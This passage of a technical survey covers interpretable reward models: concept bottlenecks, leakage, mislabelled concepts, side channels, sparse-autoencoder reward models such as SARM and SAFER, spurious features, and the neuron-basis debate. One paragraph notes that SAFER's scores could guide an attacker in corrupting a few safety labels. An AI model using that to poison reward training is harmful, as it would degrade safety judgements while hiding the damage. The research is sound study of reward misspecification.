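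The scores in the table are best estimates. CB-RM represents each score as a Gaussian distribution with a mean and a variance. If A's original correctness score has a variance of 0.09 and B's has 0.04, the difference between them has a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.13. The model then assigns a probability of about 87% to A being the more correct response, so a person could see that this score is worth checking.

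Corrections like this are less useful for rewards than for x-rays. A radiologist looks at every x-ray, but a reward model scores too many responses during training for people to check them all. Correcting one score also doesn't change how the network scores the next response. Knab and colleagues describe a method that stores corrections and reapplies them to similar cases, but its developers tested it on images. For rewards, the named scores may be more useful for auditing a sample of decisions to find which concept the model tends to get wrong.

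### Choosing which labels to buy

CB-RM learns its concepts from labels that state which of two responses is better on a particular concept. With ten concepts, a full set would require ten labels for every pair, in addition to the overall preference. Laguna and colleagues therefore let the model choose which labels to buy, based on their expected information gain:

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction)

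The averages run over different settings of the network's parameters that are all plausible given the data so far. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a label with two possible values, it is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make the gain negative. This is the standard form.)

Suppose a model has two equally plausible settings. One gives a 90% probability that A is more correct than B, and the other gives 10%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each setting alone has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. A correctness label is expected to provide the difference, 0.53 bits, as information about which setting is right. Both settings give a 50% probability that A is clearer than B, so the average and each setting alone have an entropy of 1 bit, and the expected gain from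 a clarity label is zero. Although the model is equally unsure about both labels, only the correctness label is worth requesting.

After each round of training, CB-RM calculates the gain for every combination of a response pair and a concept, collects 320 labels and trains again.

#### Testing CB-RM on UltraFeedback

Laguna and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 requests with four responses each, drawn from a pool of 17 language models. The ten concepts were helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. GPT-4o, rather than people, supplied the concept labels.

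Concept accuracy improved fastest when the model chose which labels to request by expected information gain. The next best rule combined a concept's uncertainty with its influence on the reward, while requesting the most uncertain labels made little difference. The model predicted the preferred response about equally well under all the rules.

No people took part in the experiment. The researchers calculated the preferences as a linear combination of ten concept scores from GPT-4o, so the list of concepts was complete by design. The experiment shows that CB-RM can learn concepts efficiently when preferences depend on those concepts, but it can't show whether human preferences break down into concepts this way, or whether people would agree with GPT-4o about which response is more honest.

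It is also odd that better concept scores didn't lead to better predictions of preferences that depended entirely on the concepts. Laguna and colleagues suspect that noisy or biased feedback was the cause. Another possibility is that the network could already predict the preferences from scores that didn't measure the concepts they were named after.

The benefit of extra concept labels also depended on which language model turned the text into numbers for CB-RM. The labels helped with Llama 2 but made little or no difference with the newer Llama 3. The researchers suggest that Llama 3 had seen UltraFeedback during its training. It may also represent ideas like correctness and readability better, in which case concept labels would matter less as language models improve.

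### Bottlenecks inside game-playing agents

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) put the bottleneck in the agent instead of the reward. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes their SCoBots, agents that choose actions based on concepts such as the distance between two objects. A decision tree makes the choice, so people can follow each step.

In the video game Pong, the tree showed that an agent was lining up its paddle with the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball. The opponent always follows the ball, so the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball had a correlation above 0.99, and the spurious feature worked well. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agent's score dropped to the level of random play. Ordinary deep-learning agents failed in the same way, although heat maps of what influenced them had highlighted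 the ball as well as the paddles. The researchers removed the opponent from the concept list, and the resulting agent could play both versions of the game.

This worked partly because the agents got the positions of all objects from the game's memory. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) replaces that memory access with components that learn without labels.

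Concept labels are harder to supply in games than in image recognition because an agent passes through millions of situations. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of labels needed by alternating between learning concepts and learning to play. Several copies of the concept network make predictions, and the method collects labels for situations where they disagree. In five environments, the agents earned close to the maximum reward with 300 to 5,000 concept labels, while an earlier method used 1 million to 15 million. However, these labels came from the games' software and were more reliable than labels from people would be.

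### Leakage

A concept score can contain more information than the concept's name suggests. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) demonstrated this leakage with a model that had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". One network gave each concept a continuous score, and a second network predicted odd or even from those scores. The correct value of both concepts is "no" for a 7 and for an 8, so the correct values can't distinguish the two digits. But if a typical 7 scores 0.01 on "is a 4" and a typical 8 scores 0.03, the second network can learn to tell them apart. Leakage occurred even with random concepts unrelated to the task, and increased with the number of concepts.

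*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that calculating the concept scores projects the image into a space with fewer dimensions, which preserves some of the image's structure whether or not the concepts are relevant.

Small differences in a reward model's honesty score could encode the length of a response. The model would then reward length while appearing to reward honesty, and correcting the honesty score would also erase the information about length, with unpredictable effects on the reward.

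*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes this from leakage between concepts, where the score for honesty also contains information about correctness. It points out that leakage between concepts may even help, because a network can use one score to compensate for mistakes in another.

#### How to measure it

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the scores provide about the outcome beyond what the concepts themselves provide:

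leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the outcome, c is the list of yes/no values for the concepts, and ĉ is the list of continuous scores. Suppose honesty is the only concept, and people choose the first response in half of the pairs where both responses are honest. Knowing that both are honest leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the choice. If the exact honesty scores let us predict each choice with 90% confidence, 0.47 bits remain, so the scores leak 0.53 bits.

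In practice, researchers have to train a classifier to estimate how much the scores reveal, and the estimate can depend on the classifier. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found this dependence in a related measure, tested mainly on synthetic data. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) instead trains one classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, starting with the concepts least related to the task. If the predicted concepts work better, they must contain extra information. According to Knab and colleagues, the field still has no standard test.

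A simpler check is to correct some concepts and see whether the predictions improve. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats a drop in accuracy as a sign that the correction removed leaked information. Losing that information would explain why corrections made the 2020 model with the small λ worse.

#### How to reduce it

The surest way to prevent leakage is to train the two networks separately and round every concept score to yes or no. This "hard" bottleneck has no leakage by definition, but it also discards useful information, such as whether a response is partly correct. In tests reported in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), hard bottlenecks started with much lower accuracy and improved slowly when only a few concepts were corrected. The paper's method keeps continuous scores but adds a penalty that limits how much information they carry.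 Its accuracy rose steadily with each group of concepts that the researchers corrected, as expected if each score measures the concept it is named for.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* penalizes only leaked information about the outcome. The penalty also substantially reduced leakage between concepts, so it may be enough for both kinds of leakage.

These results come from classification tasks, and neither reward model has been tested the same way. CB-RM combines continuous scores with joint training, which makes it particularly prone to leakage. Laguna and colleagues acknowledge the problem but don't measure it. ArmoRM learns its ratings before its weights, so fitting the weights to preferences can't change the ratings. But the ratings come from a network that had already learned to predict preferences, so they may contain leaked information too.

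### Mislabelled concepts

A concept network also copies mistakes in its labels. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues found that wrong concept labels reduced performance by up to 25%, even when the final task labels were correct (*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, 2025).

To handle wrong labels, Concept Preference Optimization (CPO) treats a label as better than a guess but not necessarily right. It samples concepts from the network's own predictions and makes an update only where the sample differs from the label. If the network gives the label a probability of p, the usual loss pushes the prediction toward the label with a strength of 1 − p, while CPO pushes it with an average strength of (1 − p)². At p = 0.5, CPO halves the push from 0.5 to 0.25. At p = 0.1, the push only falls from 0.9 to 0.81, so CPO gives little protection against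 a wrong label when the network gives that label a low probability.

In one test, the researchers randomly flipped labels for the bird attributes, more often where the original annotators had been unsure. The usual method then identified 73.3% of the birds, and CPO 79.3%. Without the added errors, the figures were 75.3% and 80.0%, so most of the difference was already there. The errors lowered accuracy by 2.0 percentage points for the usual method and 0.7 for CPO. CPO therefore seems more robust, but the test mainly shows that it is a better way to train this network.

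Consistent errors are a bigger problem than random ones, as they are with the reasons people give for their choices. If GPT-4o tends to rate longer responses as more helpful, a network trained on its labels will learn to do the same. When Ye and colleagues used labels from GPT-4o instead of the games' software, the agents reached 83% and 88% of the maximum reward in two environments but less than 25% in the other three. In one of the successful environments, GPT-4o got 30% of the concepts wrong and the trained agent got 31% wrong. Adding more labels sometimes made the results worse.

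A small set of careful human labels could reveal consistent errors in GPT-4o's labels, but only if people can agree on the correct labels, which is easier for a paddle's position than for honesty.

### Missing concepts and side channels

A bottleneck with a missing concept has to lose information or leak it. In one test, Penaloza and colleagues used six concepts, clearly too few, to sort celebrity photographs into 256 classes. A plain bottleneck got 28.3% right, while a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score, got 35.1%. Those lists of numbers can hold details that the six concepts don't cover, so at least part of the improvement probably comes from leakage.

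The obvious fix is to add concepts. Knab and colleagues describe some methods that test candidate concepts and keep those that improve predictions, and others that ask a language model for a long list. Both can recover accuracy, but a list of several hundred concepts is hard to inspect. It is also hard to tell when the list is complete without knowing everything that matters. Sparse autoencoder reward models instead search for the additional features inside the network.

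Another option is to accept that the list is incomplete and add a side channel, an unnamed connection that lets information bypass the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that without one, accuracy can drop substantially when the concepts don't cover the task. But Koh and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the side channel may also learn about the named concepts, so correcting a concept no longer removes its whole effect.

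Suppose the reward model for the rice question has a side channel that adds 1.5 to the reward of response A and 0.3 to that of response B. The channel was meant to capture qualities missing from the list, but it has also learned that confident answers are usually correct, and A sounds confident. The rewards are now 4.1 for A and 2.5 for B. When the person lowers A's correctness score to 0.2, A's reward falls to 2.7, still higher than B's, so the correction no longer reverses the preference.

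Koh and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, limiting the side channel's influence or training it against an opponent that tries to recover the named concepts from it. Delfosse and colleagues left the side channel out of SCoBots to keep the agents understandable, and the agents still matched ordinary deep-learning agents on nine Atari games. That is encouraging, but a few objects and distances describe most of what matters in those games. ArmoRM and CB-RM also have no side channel for the response, so their results don't show how much a side channel would improve a reward model's accuracy.

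If a reward model has a side channel that simply adds to the reward, it can at least output the channel's contribution to each decision. Before the correction, A led B by 1.6, of which 1.2 came from the side channel. The named concepts accounted for only a quarter of the preference, which anyone reading their scores would need to know.

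## Features found by sparse autoencoders

If a list of concepts leaves out something people care about, a neural network may still have represented it while processing the response. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network used to look for such features. It rewrites another network's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a learned list, and people or language models name the features afterwards. *From Weights to Words* instead starts with written reasons and then finds directions that match them.

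### How the autoencoder works

At each layer, a language model represents text as vectors of several thousand numbers. Looking at these numbers one at a time often reveals little. The standard explanation, called superposition, is that the network stores more features than each vector has numbers by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. A common version has two steps:

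z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the internal vector and b is a learned offset. The encoder, W_enc, calculates a score for every feature, and TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The resulting vector, z, records which features are active and how strongly. The decoder, W_dec, holds one direction per feature. It multiplies each active feature's direction by its score and adds the results to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to minimise the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Other versions have no fixed K and penalise the sum of the scores instead.

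Suppose a network stores three features in two numbers. Warnings point along (1, 0), lists along (0, 1) and apologies along (0.6, 0.8). A response with an apology of strength 2 produces the vector (1.2, 1.6). Someone reading the two numbers separately would conclude that the response contains a warning and a list. An autoencoder that has learned the three directions scores them at 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. If it keeps only the highest score (K = 1), it keeps the apology and reconstructs the vector exactly.

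This training uses no human feedback. The autoencoder learns whichever features best reconstruct the vectors, so it favours large, common differences over rare ones. If a missing safety warning decides only one comparison in a thousand, the autoencoder may never learn a feature for it.

### Naming the features and testing the names

The features of a newly trained autoencoder are numbered but not named. To name a feature, researchers collect texts that activate it strongly and ask a language model what the texts have in common. The answer is a guess from a few examples, so researchers need to test it on new texts.

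Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used such a test in *What's In My Human Feedback?* on features that describe how two responses differ. GPT-5 proposed a name for each feature five times, each time after reading a different set of five response pairs with scores in the top 5%. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then used each name to judge which response had more of the feature in each of 300 new pairs. The researchers kept the name whose judgements correlated best with the feature's scores, and discarded the feature if the correlation wasn't statistically significant.

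On average, 19.6 of 32 features passed. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal components analysis, only 4.9 did, so the autoencoder's features are easier to name. But the average correlation was only 0.33, so a typical name explains about 11% of the variation in its feature's score. A correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, given 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features. Even a perfect name would have a correlation below 1, because the judge could only answer "A", "B" or "neither", while the scores are continuous. Movva and colleagues advise using the names as a starting point and reading examples with high, middling and low scores.

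### What human feedback contains

This work aimed to find out what people's comparisons contain before anyone trains a reward model on them. The method turns each response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. An autoencoder, trained separately for each dataset, then describes the difference with 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. Feature values can be negative, so a feature for emojis might be +2 if response A uses more of them and −2 if B does.

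Finally, the researchers estimate how each feature relates to people's choices:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here σ is the logistic function, z is the feature's score, and ℓ is the difference in word count. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice among pairs with the same ℓ, and α accounts for any overall tendency to choose A.

The next table shows how well all the features together predict people's choices in five datasets. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random pair in which people chose A than to a random pair in which they chose B. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The last column shows the features' gain over guessing divided by the black-box model's gain.

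| Dataset | Black-box reward model | Full embeddings | 32 features | Features' share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

The 67% is the average of the five shares. Dividing the average gain of 0.172 by 0.266 instead gives 65%. The features keep 84% of the gain from the embeddings that the autoencoder started with. About two-thirds of the gap between the features and the black-box model therefore comes from the embeddings, which lack information that a black-box reward model can use. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, because embeddings are unlikely to show which answer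 is right. The features would probably do worse on those questions.

A few nameable features explain nearly everything a black-box model can predict about Chatbot Arena, but less than a third of what it can predict about HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants.

Some annotators in Community Alignment explained in writing why they chose a response. GPT-5 judged that 60.4% of 5,000 such explanations matched at least one of the four active features. However, 33.3% matched at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features, so some of the matches are probably due to broad feature names or lenient judging.

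Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model proposes principles. They took each method's top ten features for each of five datasets. Forty-three of the 50 autoencoder features significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be general, such as answering directly with specifics, and did not include one of the most important patterns in Chatbot Arena, a preference for unsafe responses.

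#### Preferences a dataset can't measure, and ones it shouldn't teach

If both responses in every pair are equally formal, comparisons can't show whether people like formality, however many are collected. An autoencoder can reveal such gaps before anyone pays for labels, because it only needs the responses. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values, and those responses differ more in what they recommend.

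The preferences in these datasets also conflict. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowers a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowers it by 14 percentage points. Flippant jokes help on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine such datasets, and a reward model trained on the mixture has to average these preferences or infer which one applies.

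In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowers a response's chance of winning by 34 points. Annotators don't seem to oppose sustainability, since 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest responses brought it up when it was irrelevant to the request. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability in general, including when someone asks about it.

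Movva and colleagues state that their features are correlational and may not be what causes people's choices. The regression controls for length, but a feature's estimated effect can still include the effects of anything else that accompanies it. The researchers add that a model can learn a feature that isn't causal, so a spurious feature is still worth finding.

They then took the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the preferred and rejected responses, and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, while the other scores stayed within the margin of error. Random guessing would get 25%, so the original model had learned to prefer unsafe responses. This experiment is stronger evidence than the regression because changing these pairs changed what the reward model learned. But the new model no longer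 reflects what these annotators chose, and someone had to read the feature's name, look at the examples and decide that the annotators were wrong.

Other features capture differences in taste that a developer might want to preserve. On average, people in Community Alignment preferred lists to paragraphs, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning the weight on this one feature separately for each person, from up to 16 of their conversations, improved predictions by up to 1.1%. A developer can thus personalise formatting while keeping political features the same for everyone.

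### SARM: a reward model made of discovered features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put the autoencoder inside the reward model. They build their model, SARM, in four stages:

1. **Find the features.** They train an autoencoder on vectors from the middle layer of Llama 3 as it reads 50 million passages of web text. They only use the vector at the end of each sentence, which tends to reflect the meaning of the whole sentence rather than a single word.
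2. **Rebuild the model.** They remove all the layers above the middle one, along with the decoder. The encoder stays, and its numbers no longer change.
3. **Learn the weights.** They train one weight per feature on about 80,000 preference comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss. The layers below the encoder also continue to learn.
4. **Name the features.** They run the finished model on another set of responses, and GPT-4o names the features from the sentences that activate them.

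The reward is then a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_Mz_M

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, SARM's sparse autoencoder has about 65,000 features, but only 192 are active for any response. Unlike ArmoRM or CB-RM, SARM needs no ratings or labels for individual concepts.

On RewardBench 2, the SARM built from this model scored 73.6. Skywork's black-box reward model, which is nearly twice as large, scored 71.8, and ArmoRM scored 66.5. Making the reward a sum of discovered features therefore didn't reduce accuracy in this comparison. Two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2, but the researchers give no black-box model of the same size for comparison.

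The score provides less evidence about the features themselves. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a random layer of the same size, the model still scored 68.4, higher than ArmoRM. In tests on a smaller model, they varied the list of features from half to twice its original length and the number of active features from 48 to 240, and the score stayed between about 62 and 64. Very different lists of features can therefore produce almost equally accurate rewards, so accuracy can't show which list describes people's reasons.

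#### Changing a weight

Since only a few features are active for each response, changing one feature's weight leaves the reward of most responses unchanged. To test this, Zhang and colleagues found the feature most associated with preferred responses in a set of safety comparisons and multiplied its weight by a constant. Rewards rose for good responses to safety requests but hardly changed for bad responses to those requests or for responses to any other requests. This shows that a developer can make a targeted change, but not that the feature measures safety, since the researchers chose it for its association with preferred responses, which could have something else in common. They report how the rewards shifted but not whether the edited model made better choices.

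The features' names add to this uncertainty. One feature with a positive weight is named "ethical considerations", but the sentences that activate it include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A developer who raised its weight to encourage ethical answers might also reward polite endings. The researchers acknowledge that the features are not guaranteed to match concepts people want.

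SARM also shares a weakness with jointly trained concept bottlenecks. The encoder learned its features from the original Llama 3, but the layers below it change during reward training, so a feature that at first responded to warnings might respond to something else by the end. Naming the features after training avoids outdated names, but because the decoder is gone, researchers can no longer check whether the features still reconstruct the vectors.

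### SparseRM and SAFER

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing autoencoder and leaves the language model unchanged. It picks the 128 features that are active more often in preferred responses and the 128 that are active more often in rejected ones. It then measures how far the model's internal vector points in the direction of each feature, and trains a small network to turn these 256 measurements into a reward.

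Trained on only about 1,000 examples, SparseRM was more accurate than most of the ordinary reward models it was compared with, and it did best on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test. It had less than 1% as many trainable parameters as those models. The next table compares it with versions that used other inputs.

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected feature directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
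| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| The whole internal vector | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions do nearly as well as the selected ones, so most of the accuracy comes from the language model's vector, not the particular features. The selected features had a small advantage when Liu and colleagues used the reward model to filter data for training a language model. The resulting models scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than models trained on data filtered by a reward model that used the whole vector. SparseRM is harder to interpret than SARM because all 256 measurements can affect every reward, and the small network can combine them in ways that a list of weights can't describe.

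Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, use an autoencoder to examine a reward model and clean its training data. For each of 16,384 features, they add up its activity in all the preferred responses (h⁺) and all the rejected ones (h⁻), and calculate

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ across features, and it stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 3 and 1 scores only 0.02, while one with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4. GPT-4o then rates how relevant the top features are to safety, and the researchers keep the 32 with the highest ratings.

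These features give each comparison a score for how clearly the preferred response is the safer one. Removing the 4% of comparisons with the lowest scores and retraining raised accuracy on safety from 92.3% to 94.2% for a small reward model, and from 94.9% to 96.5% for a larger one. Accuracy on ordinary chat also rose slightly. Removing 4% at random gave 93.0% for the small model and 94.3% for the larger one, so using the scores added one or two points over random removal. Removing more than 4% didn't help. The scores could also help an attacker, since using them to choose a few labels to corrupt made the reward model much worse at judging safety while its accuracy on chat stayed about the same.

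The top-ranked feature has a misleading name. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but its score of +0.59 means it is more active in the safer responses, perhaps because these include refusals that mention the harmful request. Someone who saw only the name might give the feature a negative weight and penalise those refusals.

### When a feature tracks something simpler

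Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show that a convincing set of features can measure the wrong thing. They trained an autoencoder on a language model's vectors for 2,000 pieces of reasoning, half of which had earned a high reward during reinforcement learning and half a low one. They then selected the features that best distinguished the two groups. These features separated the groups with a score of 0.79, on a scale where 0 means the groups overlap and 1 means they are perfectly separate.

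Simple checks undermined this result by showing that the features mostly detected whether a solution was complete. A classifier that only counted words and phrases could also tell the groups apart, with an AUC of 0.75 on new examples. Three facts about the text's form gave an AUC of about 0.70: its length, whether the reasoning section had a proper ending, and whether the final answer was in a box. Of the good examples, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones.

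The 0.79 was also partly a product of the selection, because all the features together scored only 0.005. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text found no features that separated the groups. These were small, single runs, and the rewards came from an automated process rather than from people, so they don't show that human preference features have the same fault. SARM could have it, though, because its feature for "calculations and programming" also responds to sentences that put the final answer in a box, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether completeness explains the feature's positive weight.

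*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (May 2026) concludes that reward models rely on "unstable" features, which help to predict preferences in the training data but change when the wording does. The paper rewrote pairs of responses without changing their meaning until a reward model reversed its preference. In other tests, it added a reassuring phrase to the worse response and a warning to the better one. A classifier using autoencoder features recognised the reworded pairs from one widely used reward model 94.6% of the time. With the model's raw vectors, the rate was 50.9%, no better than guessing.

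Removing those features was much harder than finding them. Suppressing the ones that the changes had activated most restored the right preference for 29.5% of reworded pairs in one model and 44.0% in another. It also reduced general accuracy on RewardBench 2, from 87.0% to 81.4% in the first model and from 83.0% to 59.6% in the second. The method replaces the model's vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the model probably also lost information that the features didn't capture. A learned correction based on all the features left general accuracy about the same. It fixed 81.3% and 95.2% of the pairs with added phrases, but only 20.5% and 33.3% of the reworded ones.

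### Would another autoencoder find the same features?

An autoencoder starts from random numbers, so training it again can produce a different list of features. Movva and colleagues trained two autoencoders on HH-RLHF and matched each feature in one list to the most similarly named feature in the other. They found a close match for most features, but they compared names rather than scores, and some of the matches they show are loose. One pairs a feature for questioning the user's motives with a feature for asking questions or expressing confusion instead of answering.

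Longer lists seem to be less stable. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained two autoencoders, each with about 131,000 features, on the same model and data, changing only the random starting numbers. Only 30% of the features appeared in both. TopK autoencoders, the type in SARM and SAFER, were less consistent than those that penalise the total of the scores. If a developer names a feature, adjusts its weight and later retrains the autoencoder, that feature may no longer exist.

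The length of the list also affects what counts as a feature. For Community Alignment, increasing the list from 32 to 128 features raised the number of distinct, well-named ones from 24 to 72. Across the datasets, longer lists didn't predict preferences any better. Movva and colleagues describe the length as a judgement call. An autoencoder with a longer list may split "uses lists" into "uses numbered lists" and "uses bullet points", and neither level of detail is the correct one.

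Absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is harder to notice. Suppose an autoencoder has a feature for refusals and another for refusals to give medical advice. The medical feature can represent the refusal by itself, so the autoencoder uses one fewer active feature by leaving the general one at zero. The general feature still looks like "refuses the request" in most examples, but it has a gap, so a developer who raised its weight to encourage refusals would have no effect on the medical ones. Movva and colleagues train their autoencoders so that the first eight features must also reconstruct the vectors without the other 24. This encourages a mixture of broad and narrow features, but the broad ones may still have gaps.

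### The return to neurons

In 2023, the case for sparse autoencoders seemed strong. A team at Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons, though the obvious units of a neural network, are not natural units for people to understand. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If such mixtures are arbitrary, researchers have to untangle them before they can study the individual features.

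In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. He says most of the apparent mixtures have an ordinary explanation. The cat-and-car neuron, for example, responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of that image model. In versions with a better architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main function when positive and negative activity are counted separately. He presents all this as a working hypothesis.

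Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of features as an autoencoder's. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, later studied what neurons add to a model's output rather than what makes them fire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. For example, one neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases.

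The size of these networks is still a problem. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, kept only the most active 7.8% of the neurons tested in one model, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest for each word or part of a word.

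Researchers also disagree about how much the essay proves. A report on the news site newsroomamerica.com (2026) cites two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

If Cammarata is right, developers could build a reward from a model's own neurons. A neuron multiplies a fixed direction by its activity, just as an autoencoder's decoder multiplies a feature's direction by its score. Developers wouldn't have to train an autoencoder, and they wouldn't lose information in its reconstruction. Two teams studying the same reward model would also be labeling the same units, although retraining the model could change them.

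So far, researchers have tested neurons on related tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons detect harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. This suggests that developers could use neurons to look for unexpected features in a reward model with few resources, while a trained classifier may be better when they already know which concept to measure.

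Such uses don't require anyone to interpret every neuron. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models and towards nearer-term safety work, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. For a reward model, a partial list might be enough to find out why it preferred a particular response, but it couldn't show that the model has no other spurious features. Neurons would also need the same tests as autoencoder features, because a neuron that responds to boxed answers is no better a measure of good reasoning than an autoencoder feature that does.

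## Learned feature spaces without names

People name a sparse autoencoder's features after training, and the names are often loose or misleading. A learner can also leave its features unnamed. It still describes each behaviour or response with a list of numbers, and feedback determines how the reward uses them, but nobody decides what each number means. This helps when people can recognise what they like but can't describe it. However, nobody can read the list and notice that a feature is spurious or missing.

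### Adding one learned feature to a written list

A cautious version keeps the written features and adds a learned one. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, did this for a simulated car. Their four written features covered staying in lane, keeping speed, driving straight along the road and avoiding the other car. The reward for a state x is

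r(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w₄φ₄(x) + w₅φ_nn(x)

The learned feature φ_nn is a small neural network with about 600 adjustable numbers. It takes in the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed and its distance from the other car, and outputs a number between −1 and 1. Training adjusts the network and the five weights to minimise the usual Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log P(the driver's choice)

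Here N is the number of comparisons.

Fifteen people with driving licences each compared 100 pairs of drives. The researchers trained the feature on 70 of these and used the other 30 to pick the best five of 40 training runs. Everyone then judged the same 75 new pairs. The learned feature made predictions more accurate for 14 of the 15 people, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the person whose choices the written features already predicted best.

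The network had only four inputs, so Katz and colleagues could plot what it had learned. For the first driver, the feature peaked when the car pointed straight ahead, dropped near the other car and outside the lanes, and was highest just to the left of the other car. It combined several aspects of driving, so no short name would fit it. It also had the same value in front of the other car as behind it, because the inputs gave the distance between the cars but not which was ahead. When the researchers added an input that distinguished the two positions, the feature showed that this driver preferred to be in front. As with FERL, the choice of inputs limited what the feature could represent.

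The learned feature also makes the written features harder to interpret. For some people, the learned feature favoured turning right, and a large weight on the written heading feature cancelled this out. Anyone who read only the four named weights would wrongly conclude that these people cared unusually strongly about heading.

### Asking which behaviours are alike

The feature in the driving study is specific to one person. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) wanted features that a robot could reuse for many people and tasks. Someone may want a mug carried close to the table one day and high above it the next. The robot needs the same feature, height, both times, but with a different weight. Preference comparisons are a poor way to find such features, because they reveal little about anything that doesn't affect the current preference.

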